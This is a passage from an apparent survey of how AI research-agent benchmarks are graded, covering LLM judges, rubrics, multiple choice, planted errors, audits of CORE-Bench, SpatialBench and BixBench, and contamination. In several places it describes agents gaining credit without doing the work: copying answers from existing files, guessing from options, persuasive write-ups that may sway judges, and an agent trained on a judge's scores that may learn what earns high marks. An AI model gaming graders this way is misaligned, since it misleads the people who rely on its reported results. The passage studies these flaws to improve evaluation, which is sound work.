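| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% |

The judge makes the weak agent look better and the strong one look worse, which shrinks the real gap between them from 70 points (20% versus 90%) to 46. Adding requirements doesn't correct this, because it reduces only the random variation. With 400 requirements and independent errors, the weak agent's score would usually fall between 26% and 34%, still well above its true 20%.

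An F1 of 0.83 doesn't determine the two error rates, and the real judge doesn't accept 17% of all unmet requirements. If it did, even an empty submission would score about 17%, but in PaperBench, o3-mini scored only 2.6% as an agent. That score is low partly because a submission without a script automatically gets zero for execution and results. But this rule doesn't cover code development, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored just 5%. The judge must therefore reject most obvious failures, and its false passes are probably concentrated in code that looks plausible.

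Someone who knew the two error rates could reverse the calculation. With the rates above, a reported 30.2% becomes (0.302 − 0.17) ÷ 0.66 = 20%. But the rates probably change as agents improve, since better agents write more plausible code. Correcting the scores of newer agents would require human grades for a sample of their work, which the five papers in JudgeEval can't supply.

### Allowing for different routes

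There are still strong reasons to use rubrics. If PaperBench had given credit only for complete reproductions, all the agents of 2025 would have scored about zero, and the benchmark could not have distinguished them. Rubrics also allow credit for methods that the designers did not prescribe.

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade ten bioinformatics tasks, partly because agents can complete a task in different ways. To find where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome, for example, an agent can use any of several established programs, which need different numbers of steps. Only four of the ten tasks have results that a scorer can simply mark as pass or fail.

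The grader, GPT-5.1, receives the expected results, the agent's results and a list of the files the agent produced, but not the contents of its intermediate files. It estimates how many steps the analysis needed and how many the agent completed. Its instructions prioritize evidence of completed steps over numerical accuracy. The main score is the percentage of steps completed, and the grader separately records whether the results match.

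On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and three other models, including GPT-5.2, scored above 90%. Fa and colleagues then ran GPT-5.2 four times on the same tasks to see whether its results were stable. Where the results were lists, such as lists of genes, the average Jaccard index between runs was only 0.43. On a task about evolving bacteria it was zero, so the four lists had nothing in common and couldn't all match the reference list, however many steps the agent completed. Some of this variation may come from defensible choices, but the completion score doesn't separate those from mistakes.

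Fa and colleagues also corrupted the input files for each task, and the agent failed to notice in three of the ten tasks. In one of these, it analysed a family's genetic data using scrambled information about the samples and got the wrong answer. A grader that mainly counts steps could still give such a run most of the credit. Fa and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can reward work that merely looks plausible, and they treat completion as necessary but not sufficient.

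A judge that accepts any sensible approach has to decide which approaches are sensible, and this is the kind of scientific judgement on which language models have agreed least with people.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can test a model's judgement directly by planting errors in finished work and counting how many it finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) do this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for studies of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Their benchmark uses CRED, a classification of the errors such studies can contain.

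In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. PaperBench's judge is from early 2025, so a current model would very likely do better.

The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, and an agent's failed reproduction often contains several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the models' confidence ratings too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely leave unchecked.

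Language models can also catch problems that simpler checks miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a program that traced each number in a report back to its source. The program detected every inconsistency between the report, the results file and the log, but could not detect a fabricated result that was the same in all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications, and in 21 cases it gave a sound explanation. This is a good reason to use a language model judge alongside the records and reruns that PaperBenchX requires.

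But a high detection rate means little by itself, because a checker that rejected everything would find every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested several models as reviewers of changes to scientific code, including 47 changes with planted defects and 69 without. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between none and 40 of the other changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects and also rejected the most changes without planted defects. Most of the objections to those changes identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests, but as a pass-or-fail grader, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have failed more than half of them.

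Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested 100 errors planted in psychology papers, calls this its most important limitation because nobody knows how often each type of error occurs naturally. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors that had led to published papers being corrected or retracted, and no model found more than about 21% of them. Those models are now old, so real errors may no longer be as hard to find, but the result is still a reason to use a test on real errors alongside CRED.

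All the systems in the psychology test struggled with errors of omission. A rubric should help by listing what to check, such as whether the agent repeated an experiment with five random seeds, so that the judge doesn't have to detect a missing step unprompted. But this works only for omissions that the rubric's writers anticipated.

### Persuasive write-ups and different judges

An agent can make its work look better by describing it well. PaperBench's judge sees the agent's documentation when grading every kind of requirement, so a confident README could influence the judge even when the code is incomplete. Starace and colleagues tested their judge on ordinary submissions and left tests on deliberately misleading ones to future research.

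This could affect some agents more than others. Suppose two agents each meet 40% of the requirements, and the judge correctly credits 83% of the requirements each one meets. If the judge also accepts 10% of the unmet requirements for the agent with plain documentation and 25% for the agent with persuasive documentation, the first will score about 39% and the second about 48%. Testing them on more papers would make this false difference look more certain.

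Designers can tell the judge to ignore the agent's claims. *SA-Bench* (2026), which also tests paper reproduction, tells the judge to score the code and not the README, and to give low scores to placeholders and toy versions. RECLAIM's auditor likewise treats the agent's report as unverified. These precautions are sensible, but a judge may not follow its instructions perfectly. Designers could test this directly by having the judge score the same code with a plain description and with a boastful one, then comparing the scores.

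Replacing the judge with another model can also change the scores. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compilers (software that translates programs into computer instructions), regraded 900 responses from nine models. Repeating the grading with the same judge changed each model's average by at most 1.15 points out of 100. A different judge raised the averages by 1.21 to 6.67 points, though the top three models kept their order. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese finance exams, a second judge changed the overall scores by at most 1.7 points and left the ranking unchanged.

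Rankings are therefore more stable than scores, at least on these benchmarks. Judging an exam answer is much easier than judging whether a large program implements a paper, and the astrophysics reviewers disagreed far more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report which judges they used and add judges before adding test items. Using several judges would make the result depend less on one model's quirks but would not remove mistakes that all the models share.

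### Training an agent against the judge

The risks increase when a judge's scores are also used to train the agent, as in *Replica* (August 2026), the set of figure-reproduction tasks by Falck and colleagues. It has 310 tasks from 100 papers, 242 for training and 68 for testing. The training papers are about machine learning, while the test papers apply AI to other sciences.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of an axis. This avoids the weeks of work that each PaperBench rubric took. The judge, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and the record of its work, and it can rerun the code. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five points:

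- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent used its computing time well
- whether it acted honestly and followed its instructions

The score is the average of these. Falck and colleagues used it as the reward for training Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a larger coding agent. During training, they averaged three runs of the judge to reduce random variation.

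To test the judge, they paid people with research experience to rank several attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share of (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of the pairs in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
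| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The simpler judge used the same instructions for every task. Falck and colleagues chose the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary tasks. People also often disagreed with each other, so no judge could have matched them all. Still, the rubric judge's scores agreed much more closely from run to run than they did with people's judgments. Averaging several runs gives a steadier score, but not necessarily one closer to an expert's opinion. In their shorter summary, Falck and colleagues say the human study validates that the judge captures experts' research taste, but a τ of 0.19 is weak support for that claim.

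According to this judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The comparison is not neutral, because Faraday was trained using this judge's scores and the other two models were not. Faraday never saw the rubrics, but an agent can learn what raises its score without them. The smaller lead on the test tasks could mean that Faraday's skills transfer only partly to new fields, or that it partly learned what earns high scores from this judge.

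Human comparisons provide some evidence that Faraday really improved. Falck and colleagues took 41 cases in which the judge gave Faraday a large lead and asked people to compare the attempts. People preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 cases, when random choice would have produced about 14. Some of the differences were also substantial. One task was to reproduce a figure about an agent that learns skills in a game and applies them to new problems. Faraday's version learned the skills, whereas Claude's used a library of skills written in advance, so it didn't test the main claim.

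But in the other 12 cases, people did not prefer Faraday to both rivals, even though the judge had given it a large lead. Falck and colleagues selected all 41 cases for that lead, so the results can't show whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average. The researchers say that finding out would take a larger study on randomly chosen tasks.

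## What do multiple-choice questions measure, and how do the formats compare?

A multiple-choice question can be graded without a tolerance or a judge. For the tutoring study, designers might ask how many points the scheme added to maths scores and offer the published result, 3.4, with 0.9, 12 and 20 as the other options.

Before opening the data, the agent can see from these options that the effect is positive and lies between 0.9 and 20. It can also use them to check its result. An agent that adds the head start instead of subtracting it gets 6.6, which isn't on the list, so it has a reason to look for the mistake. If it doesn't find the mistake, it can pick the nearest option, which happens to be 3.4. An agent with no result can guess and be right one time in four.

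### Correcting for guesses

Suppose an agent can solve a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score is

observed = k + (1 − k)/m.

With four options, an agent that can solve 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, or 40%, on average. An agent that can solve 60% scores 70%, so guessing shrinks the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 30. Subtracting the 25% expected from pure guessing from an observed 40%, then dividing by the remaining 75%, recovers the true figure: (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.2.

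This correction works only if the guesses are random. If the first agent could always rule out two of the four options, it would score 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%. Wrong options that match common mistakes lower the score instead. If the tutoring question offered 6.6, the agent with the sign error would pick it and fail.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from options beyond random guessing. They tested 27 language models on 15 sets of questions and compared each model's actual multiple-choice score with the score the formula predicted from its answers without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score much higher than predicted. Multiple choice remained a good guide when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably help.

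Correct options often differ from wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A language model wrote many of the wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect this makes such differences more common.

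They also tested a model on competition maths problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. Agreement between the model's multiple-choice results and its free-answer results was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer without seeing the options. When a second language model graded the free answers against the reference answers, its grades had an agreement of at least 0.97 with the program's.

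Newer models also score higher when given answer options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), models scored about 11 to 22 percentage points lower on one day's news questions without options, although comparisons between models were similar in both formats.

### One set of answers, three scores

BixBench, a 2025 benchmark in bioinformatics, can score the same analysis with or without options. Some of its tasks reproduce published studies, while others need a new analysis. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, tested a data-analysis agent on its 205 questions. One asks what percentage of the genes whose activity changes in one strain also change in another. The agent writes its own answer without seeing any options, and there are three ways to score it:

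| Regime | How the scorer treats the agent's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Open response | An LLM judge compares it with the reference answer | 100 (48.8%) |
| Multiple choice with refusal | A second model picks the matching option, or "insufficient information" | 113 (55.1%) |
| Multiple choice without refusal | A second model must pick one of the ordinary options | 132 (64.4%) |

In BixBench's original procedure, the second model also reads the notebook containing the agent's code and output. It could therefore find a correct number that the agent had calculated but not reported, and the score would then reflect the work of both models. Weidener and colleagues gave the second model only the agent's answer and the options.

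The agent thus gained 32 correct answers without further analysis, and guessing could explain most of them. If the second model had picked at random on the 105 questions that the judge marked wrong, it would have got about 26 right, for a total of 126. More likely, it often picked the option closest to the agent's answer. This can give credit for a sound answer that the judge rejected over a small difference, but it can also give credit for a wrong one. The totals don't show how often each happened. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, counts the cases in which a model's free answer was wrong but the closest option was correct. It also describes the reverse, where a model reasoned well but failed to match its result to an option.

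These scores are useful for comparing the formats but are out of date as a measure of how well agents perform. By September 2026, the best system in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) had reached 82.4% on BixBench.

The "insufficient information" option is meant to show whether an agent recognises that its analysis can't settle a question. Someone relying on the analysis would usually prefer that answer to a guess. But choosing it earns no credit on BixBench's questions, so an agent can still expect a higher score from guessing.

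In *CoRefine*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) gave language models the BixBench questions without the data. Qwen3-32B scored 38.5% with four options, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and 3.4% when a fifth option, "insufficient information", let it refuse. Jin and colleagues describe this as excessive refusal, but refusing was usually the honest answer because the model had never seen the datasets. The 38.5% is more worrying, because it suggests that some questions could be answered from general knowledge or from the options themselves. When Jin and colleagues' system pushed the model to choose an answer, the score rose only to 16.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing among all five options.

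### Does it matter when the agent sees the options?

Other benchmarks show the agent the options from the start, so it could use them to decide what to look for. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested this on agents that answer questions about videos. They saved the record of a run in which the agent had seen no options, then reopened it at the last step and revealed them. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, one agent's scores were:

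- 82.3% with the options from the start
- 79.2% with the options only at the last step
- 67.8% when a second model matched the agent's free answer to an option
- 53.3% or 58.7% when an LLM judge graded the free answer, depending on the judge

Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, showing the options only at the last step gave a score within 3.4 points of showing them from the start. Most of the benefit of seeing the options therefore came from choosing the answer rather than from a better search. The second model recovered less of this benefit, partly because it sometimes found no matching option and declined to choose, as it did for 10% of the answers in the LVBench example.

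But hiding the options until the end doesn't prevent guessing. The same agent scored 38.3% on LVBench without any video. Seeing the options may affect a data analysis more than a video search, because an agent can keep changing its calculation until the result matches one of them.

### HeurekaBench: the same findings in two formats

For *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) wrote both open and multiple-choice questions about the same published findings. They started with 22 papers on gene activity in single cells, all from Nature and Cell family journals and all with public data and code. GPT-4o extracted ten findings from each paper, along with the methods and supporting passages. Claude 4 Sonnet then described the paper's code files, selected the relevant ones and combined them into a new program for each finding.

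People ran these programs, made small repairs such as correcting column names, and kept a finding only if the output matched the paper. Of about 220 candidates, 41 findings from 13 papers remained. They dropped some findings because the public data lacked something the analysis needed, and others because they were too general to make a useful question, so the dropped findings were not necessarily false.

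A language model then wrote two multiple-choice and two open questions for every finding, with instructions to base the wrong options on plausible misreadings of the data. Panigrahi and colleagues dropped any multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet could answer without the data, and filtered the open questions in a similar way. People then removed duplicates and unsupported questions, leaving 50 of each kind.

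One open-ended question asks how the activity of certain signalling molecules changes in ageing muscle. A multiple-choice question asks which of four cell types become more common there. Some multiple-choice questions have several correct options, and the agent has to select them all. This makes guessing much harder, since there are 15 ways to select at least one of four options.

GPT-4o grades the answers to the open questions. It splits the reference answer into separate facts, checks the agent's answer for each one and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means every fact is present and backed by results from the data. A 3 means only some are, and a 2 means the answer covers facts only partially, for example by listing likely genes without evidence. A 1 means the answer omits the facts or seriously contradicts them. An agent that recalls the right answer from the literature should therefore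 score low.

To test the judge, 11 biologists scored 25 answers from one agent. The judge was within one point of the biologists' most common score on 23 of them. This test is lenient because the agent averaged only about 2, so a judge that always gave 2 would often have come as close. The rank correlation of 0.93 is better evidence, since it shows that the judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the biologists did.

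Panigrahi and colleagues ran seven models in the same scaffold, Biomni:

| Model | Open questions (1 to 5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.58 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.53 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% |

Five models spread over more than a full point on the open questions but scored between 40% and 46% on multiple choice. With only 50 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance, so multiple choice could not separate these models. Qwen3-32B had the lowest score on the open questions, not far above the minimum of 1, but came within two questions of Claude 4 Sonnet on multiple choice. Claude 4 Sonnet found 85% of the correct options, but only 66% of the options it selected were correct, so it often lost a question by selecting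 too many.

A smaller comparison of three scaffolds, all using Claude 4 Sonnet, was less informative. Biomni and BixBench's own agent scored almost the same on 22 open questions (2.31 and 2.34) and differed by one question on 18 multiple-choice ones. CellVoyager, the third scaffold, scored lowest on both formats.

The multiple-choice scores also partly reflect prior knowledge. GPT-5 answered 35% of the questions correctly without any data, not far below the better agents' scores with the data. Panigrahi and colleagues also saw agents use known literature to eliminate options. The researchers treat the open questions as the main test and recommend multiple choice only for quick checks while developing an agent. Their results support that choice, though the models they tested are now old.

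### Structured answers with rubrics on the side

Two benchmarks from LatchBio, which also made SpatialBench and scBench, combine open-ended analysis with an answer that a program can grade. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SpatialBench-Long. The agent gets raw or nearly raw data and a scientific question, but no prescribed method. It must state its conclusion using terms from a fixed list.

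In one task, the agent must identify which patterns of gene activity characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. It has to use inherited genetic marks to trace the metastases back to regions of the original tumour, then label patterns as stronger or weaker in those regions. The answer choices include tempting wrong ones, such as patterns common in metastases generally.

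A fixed list of options still gives hints, but it can make a lucky guess very unlikely. If an agent had to label each of 12 patterns as stronger, weaker or unchanged, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 possible answers.

scBench-Long, from Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *scBench-Long*, applies the same approach to single-cell data. Both teams use a paper's claims only as candidates for tasks and keep those they can reproduce. In one scBench-Long task, they swapped two labels in the data to see whether agents would examine the measurements. Many agents changed the result back to fit the biology they expected.

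A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. SpatialBench-Long considered grading intermediate steps by rule, but specifying the steps could have shown agents how to solve the task. Both benchmarks instead use LLM judges to score the record of each run against a rubric, and these scores don't count toward the benchmark result.

| | SpatialBench-Long (May 2026) | scBench-Long (June 2026) |
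|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 | 21 |
| Best pass rate | 11.1% (8 of 72 runs) | 25.4% (16 of 63 runs) |
| Average rubric score, passing runs | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Average rubric score, failing runs | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| Correlation between rubric score and passing | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Chance that a passing run has a higher rubric score than a failing one | 79% | 77% |
| Pass rate in the top tenth of rubric scores | 34% | 44% |

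Runs with high rubric scores were more likely to pass, but most runs in the top tenth still failed. (The correlations are low partly because so few runs passed.) In some of these failed runs, the agent did most of the analysis correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In others, the agent may have reached a valid conclusion that the designers had not anticipated, and both teams acknowledge that their graders would reject such an answer. An expert would have to review the runs to determine how many were of each kind.

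The rubrics would also have ranked the models differently. On SpatialBench-Long, Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, with eight, but its average rubric score was 46.5%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% but passed only four times in the same scaffold. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93, so random disagreement between judges doesn't explain the difference. Diks and colleagues think flaws in the rubrics or the reference answers may explain it.

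### Two submissions under every format

An invented example shows how much the format can matter. A paper reports that a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.74, meaning that at any given time, patients who take it die at 74% of the rate of those who don't. In the open-ended version of the question, the grader accepts any answer within 5% of 0.74, which is 0.703 to 0.777. The multiple-choice version has four options, 0.74, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.35.

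Agent A doesn't remove duplicate patient records and gets 0.76. Agent B removes them and gets 0.81, using a statistical model that differs from the paper's but that an expert would consider equally sound.

The rubrics in the table give equal weight to four requirements: removing the duplicates, fitting the right kind of model, producing a hazard ratio with code that runs, and matching the published result within 5%.

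| Format | Agent A (0.76, duplicates left in) | Agent B (0.81, sound alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Number within 5% | Pass | Fail |
| Rerun that only checks whether the code gives the reported number | Pass | Pass |
| Multiple choice | Pass | Pass |
| Multiple choice with refusal | Pass | Pass or fail |
| Structured answer: does the drug raise or lower the death rate? | Pass | Pass |
| Rubric that requires the paper's model | 75% | 50% |
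| Rubric that accepts any suitable model | 75% | 75% |
| The same rubric without the published result | 67% | 100% |

The numerical grader misjudges both agents because the duplicates move the estimate by only 0.02, while the change of model moves it by 0.07. An LLM judge that compares free answers with the reference would probably make the same mistakes if its instructions included the 5% tolerance. Both agents pass the rerun because each program reliably produces the number its agent reported.

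Multiple choice passes both because 0.74 is the nearest option to 0.76 and to 0.81. That is the right result for B, but it depends on the wrong options being far from 0.81. If one had been 0.80, B would have picked it and failed. With a refusal option, B's result depends on whether the agent, or the second model choosing for it, treats 0.81 as close enough to 0.74.

The designers could try to catch A by offering 0.76, the result of leaving the duplicates in, as a wrong option. A would then fail, but so would B, because 0.76 is closer to 0.81 than 0.74 is.

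Only the last rubric ranks B above A, because its designers thought to ask about duplicates, accepted other models and gave no credit for matching the paper. It would also give full marks to an agent that removed the duplicates and chose a suitable model but then made a mistake the rubric doesn't cover, even if the agent's hazard ratio came out at 1.35.

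## How often does a benchmark pass bad work or fail good work?

In the invented drug study, it was clear which agent had done better work. On a real benchmark, someone has to check the scorer's grades against what the agents did. The teams that have tried this found many faulty tasks. The number of wrong grades those faults caused is harder to determine, because a fault affects only the agents that get far enough to reach it.

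### Reading the logs of CORE-Bench Hard

The most detailed of these audits led to CORE-Bench v1.1. Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of their best agents on the 45 original Hard tasks. Because the logs are long, they first had GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 search them with Docent, a tool that flags behaviour described in a rubric. People then read the logs of every failed task and every task the models had flagged.

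For each task, the team compared the grade with separate judgements of whether the agent had reproduced the paper properly (the process) and whether it had then worked out the answer properly (the computation).

| Grade | Process | Computation | Likely explanation | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Right | Right | Sound work | Keep the task |
| Pass | Right | Wrong | The agent ran the code but took the answer from an existing file | Remove it |
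| Pass | Wrong | Right | The agent ran only the part it needed | Keep it |
| Pass | Wrong | Wrong | The agent guessed or used an existing file | Remove it |
| Fail | Right | Right | The question, reference answer or grader is faulty | Correct it |
| Fail | Right | Wrong | The agent made a mistake | Keep it |
| Fail | Wrong | Right | The agent reported its answer wrongly | Keep it |
| Fail | Wrong | Wrong | The agent made a mistake | Keep it |

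The team also removed tasks that no agent could solve, for example because a dataset had gone offline.

Fifteen of the 45 tasks contained errors:

- **Grading (7 tasks):** the grader rejected correct answers. In one task, the paper's code gave an accuracy rounded in a figure and unrounded in a text file. The reference answer came from the figure, so an agent that read the text file failed.
- **Unsolvable (4):** the task needed data or software that was no longer available, or its results changed from run to run.
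- **Question (3):** the wording was wrong or unclear. One question required the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without saying which.
- **Reference answer (1):** the question required the highest value on an axis, but the reference answer was the lowest.

In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from files that existed before it ran anything. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 had at least one. The team removed 16 of those 31, corrected the other 15 and added ten new tasks.

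Some shortcuts didn't require finding the answer in a file. One question required the label of the blue line in a plot. Matplotlib, a common plotting package, assigns colours in a fixed default order, so an agent could work out which line would be blue without drawing the plot. Another required the number of arguments of a certain kind, which an agent could get by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a data file.

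The count of 20 depends on what the team considered acceptable. The team allowed agents to run only the necessary part of a paper's code, but did not accept tasks that needed only a trivial operation on an existing file. An agent could still have done the full analysis in any of these 20 tasks, so the number of false passes could be much lower.

Other faults came from changes in software. One question required a value from a curve that shows how well a model separates two groups. The answer differed between Python 3.6, which the original paper used, and Python 3.12 with recent packages, so an agent could run the right code and still fail.

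### Why the faults appeared so late

When Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench in 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the Hard tasks. Many attempts failed because the agent couldn't install compatible software, so agents rarely got far enough for a rounding problem to affect their scores.

Stronger agents exposed the faults. The designers of one task had run its code three times and got the same answer each time. Several later agents then failed the task without any apparent mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

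Problems with the benchmark caused most of a strong agent's apparent failures. In December 2025, the automatic grader marked Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code as failing 10 of the 45 tasks. Only two failures remained after the Princeton team checked its answers by hand and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. The announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports a score of 78% before these corrections and 95% after them.

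The same faults would have lowered a weaker agent's score much less. If a fifth of tasks have a grader that rejects correct answers, an agent that can do 20% of the tasks will lose about 4 points, which leaves its score nearly right. An agent that can do 95% will lose about 19 points and appear unable to do almost a quarter of the tasks.

Repairing a grader that fails good work can also make it pass bad work. In one task, the paper's code produces three different p-values, and the question is unclear about which one to report. The corrected grader accepts all three, which is fair to an agent that understood the question differently but also passes an agent that picked one of them at random.

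### Having experts solve the tasks

Another way to check a benchmark is to have people take it. LatchBio did this in *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, after the benchmark had grown to 159 problems. Six experts received the same instructions and data as the agents, and the benchmark's own grader scored their answers. They passed 94 problems, or 59%.

Some problems failed because the experts made mistakes, as each had to solve five or six problems a day. LatchBio therefore gave the 65 failed problems to a larger group of 28 experts, who each had about three problems and two days to solve them. This group passed 21 of the 65. LatchBio added these to the first 94, making a verified set of 115.

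In one of the failures, the agent has to measure whether two kinds of brain cell become inflamed together in old and young mice. The expert's correlations were 0.14 and 0.29, and the reference answers were 0.32 and −0.17. Both pairs supported the same conclusion about ageing. The instructions left some choices open, including how close two cells must be to count as neighbours. In another failure, the expert found a correlation of 0.85 between two genes in bone tissue, and the expected answer was 0.62. Both values showed that the genes were strongly linked, but the result depended heavily on how the analyst put the measurements on a common scale.

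Agents scored an average of 11.6 percentage points higher on the verified set, and their ranking stayed the same. Some of that increase may come from removing hard problems rather than faulty ones. LatchBio also gave the second group ten problems that the first group had passed, and the second group failed two of them. This shows that experts can fail a sound problem, so some of the 44 excluded problems may be sound but hard.

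A verified problem may still have faults, because verification shows only that at least one expert reached the reference answer. Another expert with an equally good method might fail.

### Checking the parts of a task against each other

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a program that looks for faults in benchmark tasks without running an agent. It has a language model check a task's instructions, reference program, scoring script and software setup against one another for contradictions.

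Experts and students had reviewed the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, but a later check still found 12 defects, which the benchmark's designers confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference program used a different one. Another task required the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures. The scoring script searched that list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

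The best single model found 10 of the 12 defects using only the task files. This doesn't show how many defects it would miss elsewhere, because the 12 came from Tu and colleagues' own audit. BixBench is a better test because people had already corrected some of its questions.

Those corrections came from Phylo, a company that makes a biology agent called Biomni Lab. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) explains that the company doubted the benchmark because its users found agents more helpful than the agents' scores suggested. Phylo reviewed a sample of BixBench questions with several experts, removed some and kept 50, which it named BixBench-Verified-50. It revised the wording or the reference answer of 17 of those 50.

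Some questions were unclear, such as one that didn't say whether "benign" included "likely benign". Some reference answers were wrong. In one case, the original analysis had applied DESeq2, a program that expects raw gene counts, to already normalised data.

Tu and colleagues divided the 17 revisions into 24 issues. At least one of BenchGuard's five models identified 20 of them, and the best single model identified 13. Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost less than $15 in total. The models also flagged a task in which the reference program dropped two samples, a step the instructions didn't mention. The experts had not marked this as a problem.

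However, the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and many were minor warnings or requests for clarification. When Tu and colleagues went through the findings that matched no expert revision, they judged only 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these came down to five distinct problems. BenchGuard is therefore good for telling people where to look, but its raw count says little about how faulty a benchmark is. (The comparison is also not fully independent, because several of BenchGuard's authors work at Phylo.)

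Phylo ran the same four agents on the full benchmark and on its corrected subset:

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 points |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 points |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 points |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 points |

Phylo concludes that a meaningful share of the original failures came from the benchmark. That is very likely true, but the table can't show how large the share was, because the two columns cover different questions. Revising 17 of 50 questions can raise a score by at most 34 points, and only if the agent failed all 17 before and passed all 17 afterwards. The top two agents gained more than that, so the choice of questions or chance must explain part of the difference. Scores on the original wording of the same 50 questions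 would separate the effect of the revisions from the effect of the choice of questions.

Phylo also chose which questions to keep, and its own product, Biomni Lab, came first and gained the most. Biomni Lab also led on the full benchmark, so this isn't evidence of bias, but it is a reason for an outside check. The corrected questions at least seem answerable. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, an April 2026 preprint, reports that other agents have since come close to full marks.

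### Remembered and looked-up answers

None of these checks would catch an agent that already knew the answer. Ding and colleagues argue that contamination matters most for benchmarks built from published papers, because those papers are very likely to be in the models' training data.

The simplest test is to ask the agent for the answer without giving it the data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had agents reanalyse 180 published studies. In a separate test, the agent received only a study's reference and claim, and had to state the effect size. The team flagged studies where the answer was within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's d, which measures an effect in standard deviations. The overall results were largely the same after accounting for these studies. The team also read the agents' reasoning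 and found no signs of copying.

Another comparison also suggests that the main agent was not copying the published results. It came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24% of studies when given the full paper, which includes those results, and in 22% when given only the abstract. If the agent had been copying, the full paper should have helped it much more.

This kind of test can err in both directions. An agent may guess an effect size correctly without remembering it, especially when most effects in a field are about the same size. It may also remember which variables a paper used but not the effect size, and Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

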